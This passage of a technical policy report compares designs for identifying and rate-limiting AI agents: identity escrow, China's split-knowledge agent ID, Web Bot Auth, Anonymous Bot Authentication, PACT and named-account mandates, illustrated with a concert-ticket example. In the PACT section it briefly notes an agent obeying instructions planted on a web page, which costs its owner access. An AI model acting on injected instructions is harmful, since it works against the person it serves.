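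| A data protection authority | 2 | 15 |
| A civil liberties group | 3 | 19 |

Any two points determine the line and therefore its starting value. For example, the court and the authority can compute 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. One point alone is consistent with any starting value. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, which makes this exactly true. The parties can decrypt a record without ever assembling the key. Each applies its own share to the encrypted number, and combining the results in the same proportions decrypts only that record.

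The designer has to choose t, the number of parties who must cooperate to identify an owner. If each of five parties is unavailable a tenth of the time, independently of the others, requiring all five will work only 59% of the time. Requiring three will work 99% of the time, but three corrupt parties can then identify any owner. If all five answer to the same government, they are not independent, whatever the value of t.

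Escrow also weakens the privacy of a BBS showing, which otherwise hides the holder even from someone with unlimited computing power. An encrypted enrolment number hides the holder only until somebody steals the opener's key or breaks the encryption. A thief with the key could open every record that sellers have kept.

### China's split between two agencies

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national identity system for AI agents that China planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It hides an agent's owner from every business that deals with the agent, while allowing the state to find the owner. It doesn't use threshold cryptography. Two government bodies each hold half of a lookup table, an arrangement that the paper calls *split-knowledge binding*:

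| Holder | What its half connects |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | A reference number and the owner's true identity |
| State Information Center (SIC), an institution under the state planning commission | The same reference number, the owner's digital identifier, the agent's public key and the agent's address |

The reference number does not appear in any credential, and only these two bodies hold it. CNNIC, the national internet registry, issues the agent's address, which resembles an email address, but CNNIC holds neither half.

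To register, the fan would use the ministry's app, which checks the fan's face and identity. The ministry sends SIC a reference number, say R-58, and confirms that the person is real. It gives any other service a different number for the same fan. The fan then installs a connector from SIC on the machine that runs the agent. The agent gets a key pair, and SIC signs a credential that ties the public key to the fan's digital identifier. The face check happens once per person, so a second agent needs only a new key and credential. Companies go through the business register instead of the ministry.

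A service that wants accountability requires a fresh proof with every call that the agent has a verified owner, and keeps the proof as a record. He et al. call the set of actions that leave such records the *accountability surface*. A designer could require a proof for each session, each call or each message. More frequent proofs give more evidence but also make the agent's behaviour easier to link. Checking every call also means that a cancelled credential fails at the next call.

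A trace of the $560 purchase would go as follows:

1. Seller A gives the authorities its record of the call, which identifies the agent.
2. A legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, R-58.
3. The authority orders the ministry to say who R-58 is.

SIC never learns the owner's name, and the ministry never learns which agent was involved, so a thief or dishonest employee at either body gets only half of the link between agent and owner. Businesses hold nothing that leads to a name, which protects owners' privacy better than a system in which every seller sees their identity.

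Sellers can still link purchases, because an agent has the same address everywhere. The fan could use a different agent for each seller, since the proofs don't show the identifier that the agents share. But SIC can see that they share it, and so can assemble a profile of everything registered under R-58.

The same concealment prevents Seller A from enforcing its limit of four. The fan can register a second agent, and Seller A can't tell that the two have one owner, even though a court could learn who owes Seller A $560. He and colleagues acknowledge that businesses can't ban a person who keeps returning with new agents. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents without learning the name, but it is supposed to do so only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. It is unsettled which agencies count and how an owner could appeal.

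### What the split doesn't prevent

The main weakness, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone. They write that Chinese authorities can lawfully do this. No technical control blocks an improper request, and the system doesn't notify the owner.

They argue that the split at least makes tracing take more effort and leaves a record at two agencies. That is true of a single trace, but if the state ordered both agencies to hand over their complete tables, matching the reference numbers would reveal every agent's owner at once. The paper accepts that nothing technical prevents such bulk matching if the law allows it. The records are also of limited use because, although each agency may log its own step, nobody can currently combine the logs without holding both halves of the link.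 He and colleagues propose an oversight body that could demand both logs, but it doesn't exist yet.

They concede that threshold cryptography would resist abuse better. They used the split because the ministry's login service already returns only a reference number in its anonymous mode, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that service. They also point out that in practice the state would appoint the members of any threshold group.

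The authors are not independent of the system. One is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped to build the system and owns shares in the joint venture that runs it. The others work at SIC, CNNIC and the body that manages China's register of organisations. The paper discloses all of this. Red Date also developed an earlier real-name identity system with a company that the ministry wholly owns, according to *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024). Having two separate agencies is a weaker safeguard if one contractor knows both their systems, although this doesn't show that anybody shares data improperly.

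Whether the system launched on time is unclear. China has announced several similar projects since the summer, and none is clearly this one:

- In September, a state research institute, CAICT, began trials of an agent identity network in Xiamen, following a first site in Beijing, as 厦门日报, in *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), reported.
- In October, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had launched a platform that identifies agents with domain names, certificates and a transparency log.
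- On 4 November, a conference in Wuzhen saw the release of an agent registration platform, according to 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). Its description would fit, but the article doesn't name the operator.

None of these reports gives any figures on tracing. The paper by He and colleagues has no measurements either, because they wrote it before the launch. They list the figures they hope to publish, including how often agents misbehave and how often the authorities trace one. They add that zero traces could mean that the system deters abuse or that few people use it. Some of the figures are government data that they may have to withhold.

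### Does a victim need a name?

He and colleagues base their case for tracing on what they call the *ex-post attribution thesis*. Monitoring, reputation systems and blocking harmful actions in advance can keep an agent's conduct in check. But someone who has suffered fraud or a broken contract needs a defendant, and even a perfect recording of an anonymous agent doesn't identify one. In their view, only *attribution*, a reliable way to trace a harmful act through legal process to a specific legal person, carries legal force.

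A trace can work correctly and still identify the wrong person. If a broker rented the student's credential for $14, the trace of the $560 purchase leads to the student. Such a person is what He and colleagues call a *straw principal*. They expect a market in straw principals, as has happened with other real-name systems. Because the face check happens only once, one student could front for any number of agents. The police might find the broker through the student, but that takes ordinary detective work, and the student probably can't pay for hundreds of tickets.

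Tracing can also fail at a border. If the agent's owner registered in China and Seller A is in Chicago, an American court can't order the Chinese ministry to name the owner. He and colleagues say there are no agreements for recognising agent identities across borders. They predict that countries with strong courts will, and should, refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between the two groups. Even with a name, few sellers would sue abroad over $560. Small claims are also hard to pursue at home, because Seller A can't look up the buyer and has to persuade an authority to issue two orders.

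Compensation doesn't always require a defendant, though. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from motor insurers to compensate people injured by untraceable drivers. For agents, a bonding company could similarly hold a $560 deposit from the buyer until the period for disputing payments ends. It would give the agent an anonymous token proving that the deposit exists. If the buyer reversed the payment without good reason, an arbitrator would award Seller A the deposit. The bonding company would need rules and an arbitrator that both sides trusted, but Seller A would never need the buyer's name.

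This works well for a reversed payment because Seller A always finds out and knows exactly how much it lost. It works less well against touts. A broker who makes $109 a ticket gains about $437 from four. If the seller catches one such purchase in five, and the broker keeps the profit either way, the deposit has to exceed about $2,200 to make touting unprofitable. Many fans don't have that much to set aside when they buy tickets.

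Insurance would spread the cost, but an insurer wants to know who its customers are so that it can charge careless ones more. It would then hold the owner's name, which amounts to identity escrow with a private company able to reveal the name. Neither deposits nor insurance can cover unlimited harm or replace a prison sentence. The attribution thesis is therefore right about punishment and about losses larger than the money set aside, but not about every legal remedy.

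### Who should be able to find the owner?

Many people want every agent to be traceable. The Singapore Consensus, a set of ten principles for managing agents that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, includes "traceable identity". It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them AI companies and government institutes. He et al. report that companies selling identity systems commonly treat "no anonymous agents" as a minimum requirement, though the evidence for this is the companies' own marketing. Zetrix AI (2026) announced a "Know Your Agent" service with CAICT in November. In July, China issued the first 2,000 or so traceable identity codes under a new set of national standards for agents, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

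The practical argument for this position is speed. If an agent is emptying customers' accounts, the bank wants to call its operator without waiting for a court hearing. But knowing the operator, rather than the owner, may be enough for that call. "Traceable" also does not specify who can do the tracing, so it includes a system in which only a court can find the owner.

Supporters of escrow accept that somebody must be able to identify an agent's owner, and they focus on restricting when. He et al. argue that a system nobody can ever open provides "immunity" rather than accountability. They support escrow only where the agent's actions have legal consequences, businesses threaten the owner's privacy more than the state does, and the courts credibly restrain whoever does the tracing. Where the courts don't, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here." They do not judge whether China meets these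 conditions, saying that this takes legal analysis beyond their expertise.

The case against any opening capability draws on objections to *exceptional access*, meaning built-in ways for governments to read encrypted messages. In reports in 1997 and 2015, Hal Abelson and other computer scientists argued that such a mechanism makes systems more complicated and so more fragile, leads governments elsewhere to demand the same, and gives attackers one very valuable target. Intruders exploited a similar target in 2004 and 2005, when they used the lawful-interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

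He and his colleagues consider the first objection answered, because a thief would have to break into two agencies. They think the second is partly answered, because dividing a table between two offices adds no new cryptography. They admit that their design does not resolve the third. Their first reply seems too confident. Two databases are harder to steal than one, but a state-backed attacker could try to steal both, and matching them afterwards is trivial. Defenders of escrow can add that opening a record reveals a name, not the contents of a conversation. That is less reassuring when the services already hold a detailed history of what the agent did, because the name can then be attached to all of it.

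The choice matters least for the purchase that began this section, because Seller A's payment went through a bank that knows who reversed it. A court can order the bank to identify them, whether or not the credential has an opener. Escrow in the credential would help most when no payment is involved, such as when an agent publishes a post or asks about a medical condition. Some of the worst abuse by agents may occur in these cases, but they also include much of the activity for which people have the best reasons to stay anonymous.

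## Complete designs compared

A ticket seller has to choose a complete system, and one that protects privacy well may be bad at punishing abuse. In April 2026, Cloudflare described this as a *trilemma*, in which access to websites can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. "Decentralised" here means no gatekeeper decides who may take part.

Cloudflare discusses each pair informally. Written out as an argument, the reasoning is roughly this:

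1. To hold people accountable, a site attaches a penalty to some identity of theirs, such as an account or a key.
2. In a decentralised system, anyone can get a new identity without permission.
3. If users are anonymous, nobody can connect a new identity with an old one.
4. A penalised user can therefore take a new identity and escape the penalty.

By default, website visitors are anonymous but not accountable. A blocked visitor can start again, and sites spend more on defending themselves. A site can instead give up anonymity by asking visitors to log in through an account at another company, which then learns which sites they visit. Keeping both anonymity and accountability probably requires rules and somebody to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that gives the same party both. The closest precedent it cites is the certificate system for websites, where shared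 rules and public logs hold servers, but not visitors, accountable.

Whether the argument works depends on what "accountable" means. Seller A might want to stop anyone from buying more than four tickets, ban a buyer who cheated, or identify a buyer so that it can sue.

The fan who enrolls with five personhood issuers gets 20 tickets. This *limit* is looser than the seller wanted, but it still exists. The fan is also anonymous and no single issuer controls access, so the system has a fair amount of all three properties. If Seller A had to accept every issuer, a broker could become one and create a million buyers, which would make the limit worthless.

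A *ban* is harder to maintain than a ticket limit, because a spare credential gives a banned buyer a clean record, whereas it gives an honest fan only four more tickets. A two-year ban also has to hold for longer than a limit on one concert, which only has to hold until the tickets are gone. The ban fails if any of the five issuers gives the buyer a new credential during those two years.

To *sue*, the seller needs a name. Identity escrow can supply one, but then the buyer isn't anonymous to whoever can open the record.

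The trilemma is therefore a design heuristic, not a theorem. Its terms are too loose for a proof, and each of the three properties comes in degrees. Cloudflare doesn't treat it as final either. In the same post, it calls decentralisation mandatory for the open web and hopes for a system that is also private and accountable. A designer can still use the trilemma as a reminder to check how much money or effort it takes to get a new identity and who issues it.

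### Web Bot Auth

Operators have usually identified their bots by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by a list of network addresses, which may belong to a cloud company with many other customers. Web Bot Auth replaces these with signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify how it works:

1. The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a *key directory*, normally a file at a standard location on its own website.
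2. The agent's software signs each request and adds three *headers*, which are lines of information that travel with a web request.
3. The seller reads the directory's location from the headers and fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The seller finds the right key in the directory and checks the signature and its expiry time.

| Header | Contents |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The location of the operator's keys |
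| Signature-Input | Which parts of the request the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires, and a hash that identifies the key |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The seller must store each key together with the directory it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key in its own directory, wait for the seller to store it, and then sign a request that names a famous operator's directory. The seller would find a matching key and attribute the request to the famous operator. If the seller can't reach a directory, it should treat the request as unverified, not as having an invalid signature.

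The signature has to cover the seller's domain name, but it doesn't have to cover the rest of the request. If it covers only the domain name, anyone who captures a signed request can attach the signature to a different order at the same seller until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is far too long for a ticket sale. An operator can also sign a hash of the order. The specification doesn't require this, because most bots only read pages and the extra step would slow them down. Even if the signature covers the whole order, someone can send the same request twice, so the seller must also require a fresh random number and record the numbers it has seen.

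Operators cannot revoke a key quickly. If a key leaks, the operator removes it from the directory, but each seller keeps accepting it until the seller's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day in the specification's example.

When the fan's agent orders two tickets, Seller A learns which operator sent the order but not which customer it was for. It can limit the operator to 10,000 tickets, for example, but not the fan to four. Meunier and Major exclude anonymity, delegation and the authentication of human users from the protocol. Their specification lets two parties sign one request, such as an agent and the remote browser it uses. The browser's signature then shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to do so.

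A broker that runs its own agents can sign its requests, and it can set up another domain if Seller A blocks it. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

Web Bot Auth is the closest of the new designs to being a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force published its draft in September 2026 and intends it to become a standard. Cloudflare lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and itself among the operators that already sign requests.

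### Anonymous Bot Authentication

A seller that can identify every operator can also discriminate between them, for example by refusing a new assistant that competes with a business partner's. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, want to make this harder. Under their design, a site learns that a bot belongs to an approved group, but not which member it is. The version from April 2026 has four steps:

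1. The bot registers with an *attester*, which checks it against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100. The attester then signs an attestation.
2. On its first visit to a site, the bot gives a zero-knowledge proof, made with a system such as Longfellow, that it has a valid attestation. The proof includes a nullifier for that site and the current period, so the bot can use the attestation there only once per period.
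3. The site gives the bot an anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC) that works a fixed number of times.
4. The bot shows this credential with each request, and the site can't link one request to another.

Only the first proof is large. A Longfellow proof about an identity document takes 300 KB, so sending one with each of 1,000 requests would take 300 MB. Sending one such proof followed by 1,000 showings of an ARC credential takes about 0.6 MB, based on Cloudflare's measurements of ARC.

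Splitting the process also avoids making a personhood issuer share its private key with every seller, which ARC alone would require. Each seller issues and checks its own credentials and needs only the attester's public key to check the first proof.

Rescorla and Barnes are unusually clear about what their design can't do:

| A site can | A site can't |
|---|---|
| Limit how many requests each bot makes | Keep a list of particular bots to allow or deny |
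| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as belonging to a non-profit | Audit what a particular bot did |
| Admit only bots that take part in a scheme, such as payment for access | Confirm that a request comes from a service working for the site |
| Recognise approved bots that change or share network addresses | |

They left these gaps deliberately, reasoning that such controls require identifying each bot. A list of named bots does require this, but adding an anonymous blocklist to the design would let a site refuse one abuser without learning its name. Each visitor would then have to supply a proof for every entry on the list.

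The group conditions also reduce privacy. A site that accepts one attester for large non-profits and another for small ones learns more about each bot than a site that accepts one attester for all non-profits. Rescorla and Barnes warn that privacy gets worse as the conditions get finer. They also describe an attack in which a site acts as its own attester, signs each bot's attestation with a different key, and later recognises the bot by that key.

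The design has an admitted weakness to collusion. Two clients who want to use different sites can help each other exceed their limits. Suppose the fan wants tickets only from Seller A and a friend wants them only from Seller B. If each lends the other an unused credential, each can buy eight tickets instead of four. One bot can also register many times if registration is easy.

For the concert, the four-ticket limit applies to each person only if the attester is a personhood issuer. If the attester registers companies, the fan's operator gets one attestation, and all its customers have to share four tickets. If it registers accounts, a broker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. The limit also depends on how long each nullifier lasts. With a daily nullifier, the fan could buy four more tickets on each day of the sale.

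The document is an individual proposal, and Rescorla and Barnes state that it has not had significant security analysis. Their July revision replaces ARC with anonymous credit tokens (ACT), whose balance the site can change, and takes its components from the specifications for PACT. In it, they point out that the nullifier in those specifications doesn't appear to include the site's identity. If it doesn't, an attestation used at Seller A might be unusable at Seller B, and the two sellers could presumably recognise the same bot by its nullifier.

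### PACT

Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, came out of a workshop that Cloudflare hosted in London in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026) reported that the participants mainly wanted to spare people from passing the same checks at site after site. They included AI agents in browsers in this aim because such agents act for users.

Mozilla starts from the view that bots do harm by working at a scale people can't. A site that wants to prevent this doesn't need to know who its visitors are, provided each of them stays within a limit. The limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't easily get more of. PACT ties it to the user's existing relationship with an organisation, called an *anchor*. A *moderator* sets a site's limits. It is usually the site itself, but it can be a company that serves many sites.

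The fan might use PACT like this:

1. The fan pays for a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides the fan's network address. The VPN company is an anchor and gives the fan's browser a few single-use *endorsements*.
2. On the first visit to Seller A, the browser spends one endorsement. It proves that the endorsement came from one of the anchors that the seller's moderator accepts, without revealing which one.
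3. The moderator gives the browser a credential with a hidden balance of, say, four credits.
4. At each purchase, the browser proves that the balance is high enough, and the moderator returns an updated credential. It can deduct credits for suspicious behaviour and add them for good behaviour, but it never sees the balance.
5. To bar an abuser, the moderator accepts the old credential and doesn't return a new one.

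Hiding the anchor matters because an endorsement from a clinic's website would show that the fan had been there, and a list of all the fan's anchors could identify the fan. A visitor with no suitable endorsement can use a picture puzzle or an ordinary account instead.

A fan's agent can use the fan's own credential, or its operator can act as an anchor for the agents it runs. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) explain who bears the consequences when an agent misbehaves. The fan's credential looks the same whether the fan or the agent presents it. If the agent breaks the site's rules, the moderator reduces the fan's balance without the site learning who the fan is. This gives people a reason to choose their agents carefully, but a fan whose agent followed instructions on a planted web page could lose access through no fault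 of their own. Sites that want to treat agents differently can require credentials that rest on a separate group of anchors.

Hiding the anchors causes the most awkward problem. Suppose a moderator accepts endorsements from banks and from a free email service. It can't start bank customers with 20 credits and email users with two, because the difference would reveal which kind of anchor each visitor had. Mozilla concludes that everybody has to start at a level suited to the weakest anchor. Honest visitors can earn more credits later, but tickets for a popular concert may sell out in minutes, before they have earned enough.

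The moderator also can't see which anchor is vouching for abusers. Mozilla proposes that each browser supply the anchor's identity in encrypted pieces. Several organisations would then jointly compute totals from these pieces without seeing any individual entry. The moderator might learn that 9% of the credentials from one anchor led to abuse, compared with 0.1% of those from other anchors. It could then drop that anchor, but honest users who depended on it would also lose their easy access.

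A moderator that serves thousands of sites could shut somebody out of all of them for behaviour on one. Mozilla acknowledges this risk of centralisation and responds that each site can choose another moderator and each moderator can choose its own anchors. But it doesn't expect these choices to reverse the web's existing tendency towards a few large providers.

PACT suits the ticket limit less well than it suits ordinary browsing. A moderator can refuse an endorsement that has already been used, but can't stop the same person from using a different one. A fan with a VPN subscription, a bank account and a phone number might have three endorsements that Seller A accepts, and so could buy 12 tickets. A factor of three matters much less to a news site that wants to stop a bot from copying a million pages.

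Cloudflare announced in June that Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify were helping to develop PACT, and that the companies would submit it for standardisation. The technical work is now called MoLE. The architecture that Schlesinger and colleagues published in July is meant to protect users' privacy even if anchors and moderators collude or have quantum computers. Its companion, *MoLE Protocols* (2026) from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines two kinds of endorsement and three kinds of credential. Both are individual drafts. The IETF set up a mailing list to discuss MoLE, but the list doesn't belong to a working group. At the end of July, Manic reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026) that nobody could use the system. Mozilla says the system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

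### A mandate tied to a named account

The fan could avoid this new machinery by opening an account with Seller A under their own name. The fan registers the agent's key with the account and signs a mandate for two tickets at no more than $150 each. Seller A checks every order against the mandate and adds it to the account's total. If the agent orders three tickets, the seller refuses because the mandate allows only two. If the fan later buys more tickets in person, the seller refuses the fifth ticket on the account.

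This is the accountable and decentralised corner of the trilemma, since any seller can run accounts without anyone's permission. Seller A can ban the fan by name or take the fan to court. But it also has the fan's price ceiling and a permanent record of everything the fan buys there. If Seller B has an account in the same name, the two sellers can combine their records.

A name on an account is still weak evidence of a distinct person, so Seller A needs someone to check identities if it wants to count people.

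### The four designs side by side

In this comparison, the agent always runs on an operator's server. The attester in Anonymous Bot Authentication is a personhood issuer that gives each person one attestation for a period that covers the whole sale. In PACT, Seller A is its own moderator. The comparison leaves out payment and delivery because a card or an address can reveal the fan's name under any design.

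| | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous Bot Authentication | PACT | Mandate and named account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller learns | The operator | The attester, and that the buyer is within the limit | That the buyer is within the limit | The fan's name, purchases and price ceiling |
| What the operator learns | Every order | Every order | Every order | Every order |
| What the issuer learns | There is no issuer | Who the fan is, but not where the fan buys | Who the fan is, but not where the fan buys | Possibly that the fan uses Seller A, if it confirms the fan's identity |
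| Four tickets per person | No, unless the operator enforces it | Yes at each seller, except for borrowed credentials | No, four per endorsement | Only if somebody checks who holds each account |
| $300 cap across sellers | No | No | No | Only with a shared running total |
| What a stolen token allows | New orders in the operator's name until the signature expires, if it covers only the domain | The tickets that the fan hasn't yet bought from that seller | The remaining credits, after which the fan's own copy stops working | Nothing without the agent's key, if the token is bound to it |
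| Barring one abuser | Only by barring the whole operator | No | Yes, until the abuser spends another endorsement | Yes, until the abuser uses somebody else's name |

The operator sees every order in all four designs. Anonymous Bot Authentication and PACT hide the fan's name from sellers and the fan's purchases from issuers, but a fan who also wants privacy from the operator has to run the agent at home or rely on secure hardware.

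None of the designs enforces the $300 cap by itself. PACT has an adjustable balance, but the moderator sets it, not the fan, and everybody has to start with the same amount. Seller B would also normally have a different moderator. Under any of the designs, the fan can still have the bank enforce the cap by paying with a card that has a $300 limit.

Some combinations of designs make users less anonymous. Suppose Seller A asks for an anonymous credential to count tickets and a Web Bot Auth signature to identify the operator. If a million people hold the credential but only 40 of them use that operator, the seller can narrow the fan down to one of those 40.

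### Which conflicts could better technology remove?

Some of the conflicts are logical, so even unlimited computing power and perfect cryptography would not remove them. If Seller A gives bank customers more credit at the start, it learns who is a bank customer. To put a particular operator on a deny list, it must be able to recognise that operator. Two sellers can't enforce one flexible $300 cap unless information about the fan's spending passes between them, directly or indirectly. A credential can't distinguish a fan who delegates to an agent from a student who rents out an identity if both take the same steps and send the same messages.

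Other conflicts come from the time and data that proofs take on current hardware. Anonymous Bot Authentication needs its second credential only because sending a large proof with every request would take too much of both. Adding a long anonymous blocklist would be slow for a similar reason. Faster proofs would help with both problems. The suspected weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves may make these conflicts worse in the short term, because replacements for ARC and ACT will probably be slower.

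The remaining disagreements are about whom to trust. Web Bot Auth could enforce a limit of four tickets per person if Seller A trusted every operator to count its own customers, but a broker can be an operator. A personhood issuer can do the counting instead, if sellers trust it to enrol each person only once and fans trust it not to exclude them. PACT spreads this trust among many anchors, but its limit is looser. A fan might reasonably prefer to depend on a bank, a government or a phone manufacturer, and faster proofs won't settle that choice. Better cryptography can reduce what each of these organisations learns, but all of these designs still need somebody to decide who gets a credential.

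### From one proof to many

Cloudflare warns that a system like its own, which can prove one attribute, can also prove others, and that sites may begin to require them. A token that now shows somebody solved a puzzle could later show that they have an approved device, or an account with Apple or Google. People with old phones or unusual software would then lose access, even though no site had learned anybody's name.

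Seller A could first ask for proof that each buyer is a distinct person, which it needs to enforce its limit. It might then ask for proof of age because the venue has a bar, and later for proof of residence because local fans complained about outsiders. Each request might seem reasonable and would put almost no burden on the seller. German experts have raised a similar worry about official identity checks that take only one tap.

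PACT is designed to prevent this by letting only about one bit of information through. But the moderator chooses which anchors to accept, and if it accepts only one country's passport office, that bit becomes proof of nationality. Schlesinger and colleagues note that a moderator with a single anchor provides no anchor-hiding. The protection therefore depends on moderators accepting many different anchors, and sites that want strict limits have a reason not to.

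Cloudflare thinks engineers should build such systems anyway. Sites already block shared network addresses, demand accounts and record details of visitors' browsers, often without the visitors noticing. A request for a proof is at least explicit, so people can see what a site requires, and a browser or assistant can refuse to supply it. This is a fair comparison with today's web, but it is weaker if sites add the new proofs to their existing checks instead of replacing those checks.

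Refusal is also more effective when many people refuse together. A fan who refuses to prove where they live misses the concert, but a major browser that refused for all its users could force the seller to drop the requirement. When an agent runs on an operator's server, the operator decides whether to refuse. An operator that earns a commission on each ticket has little reason to do so, and the fan may never see the request.
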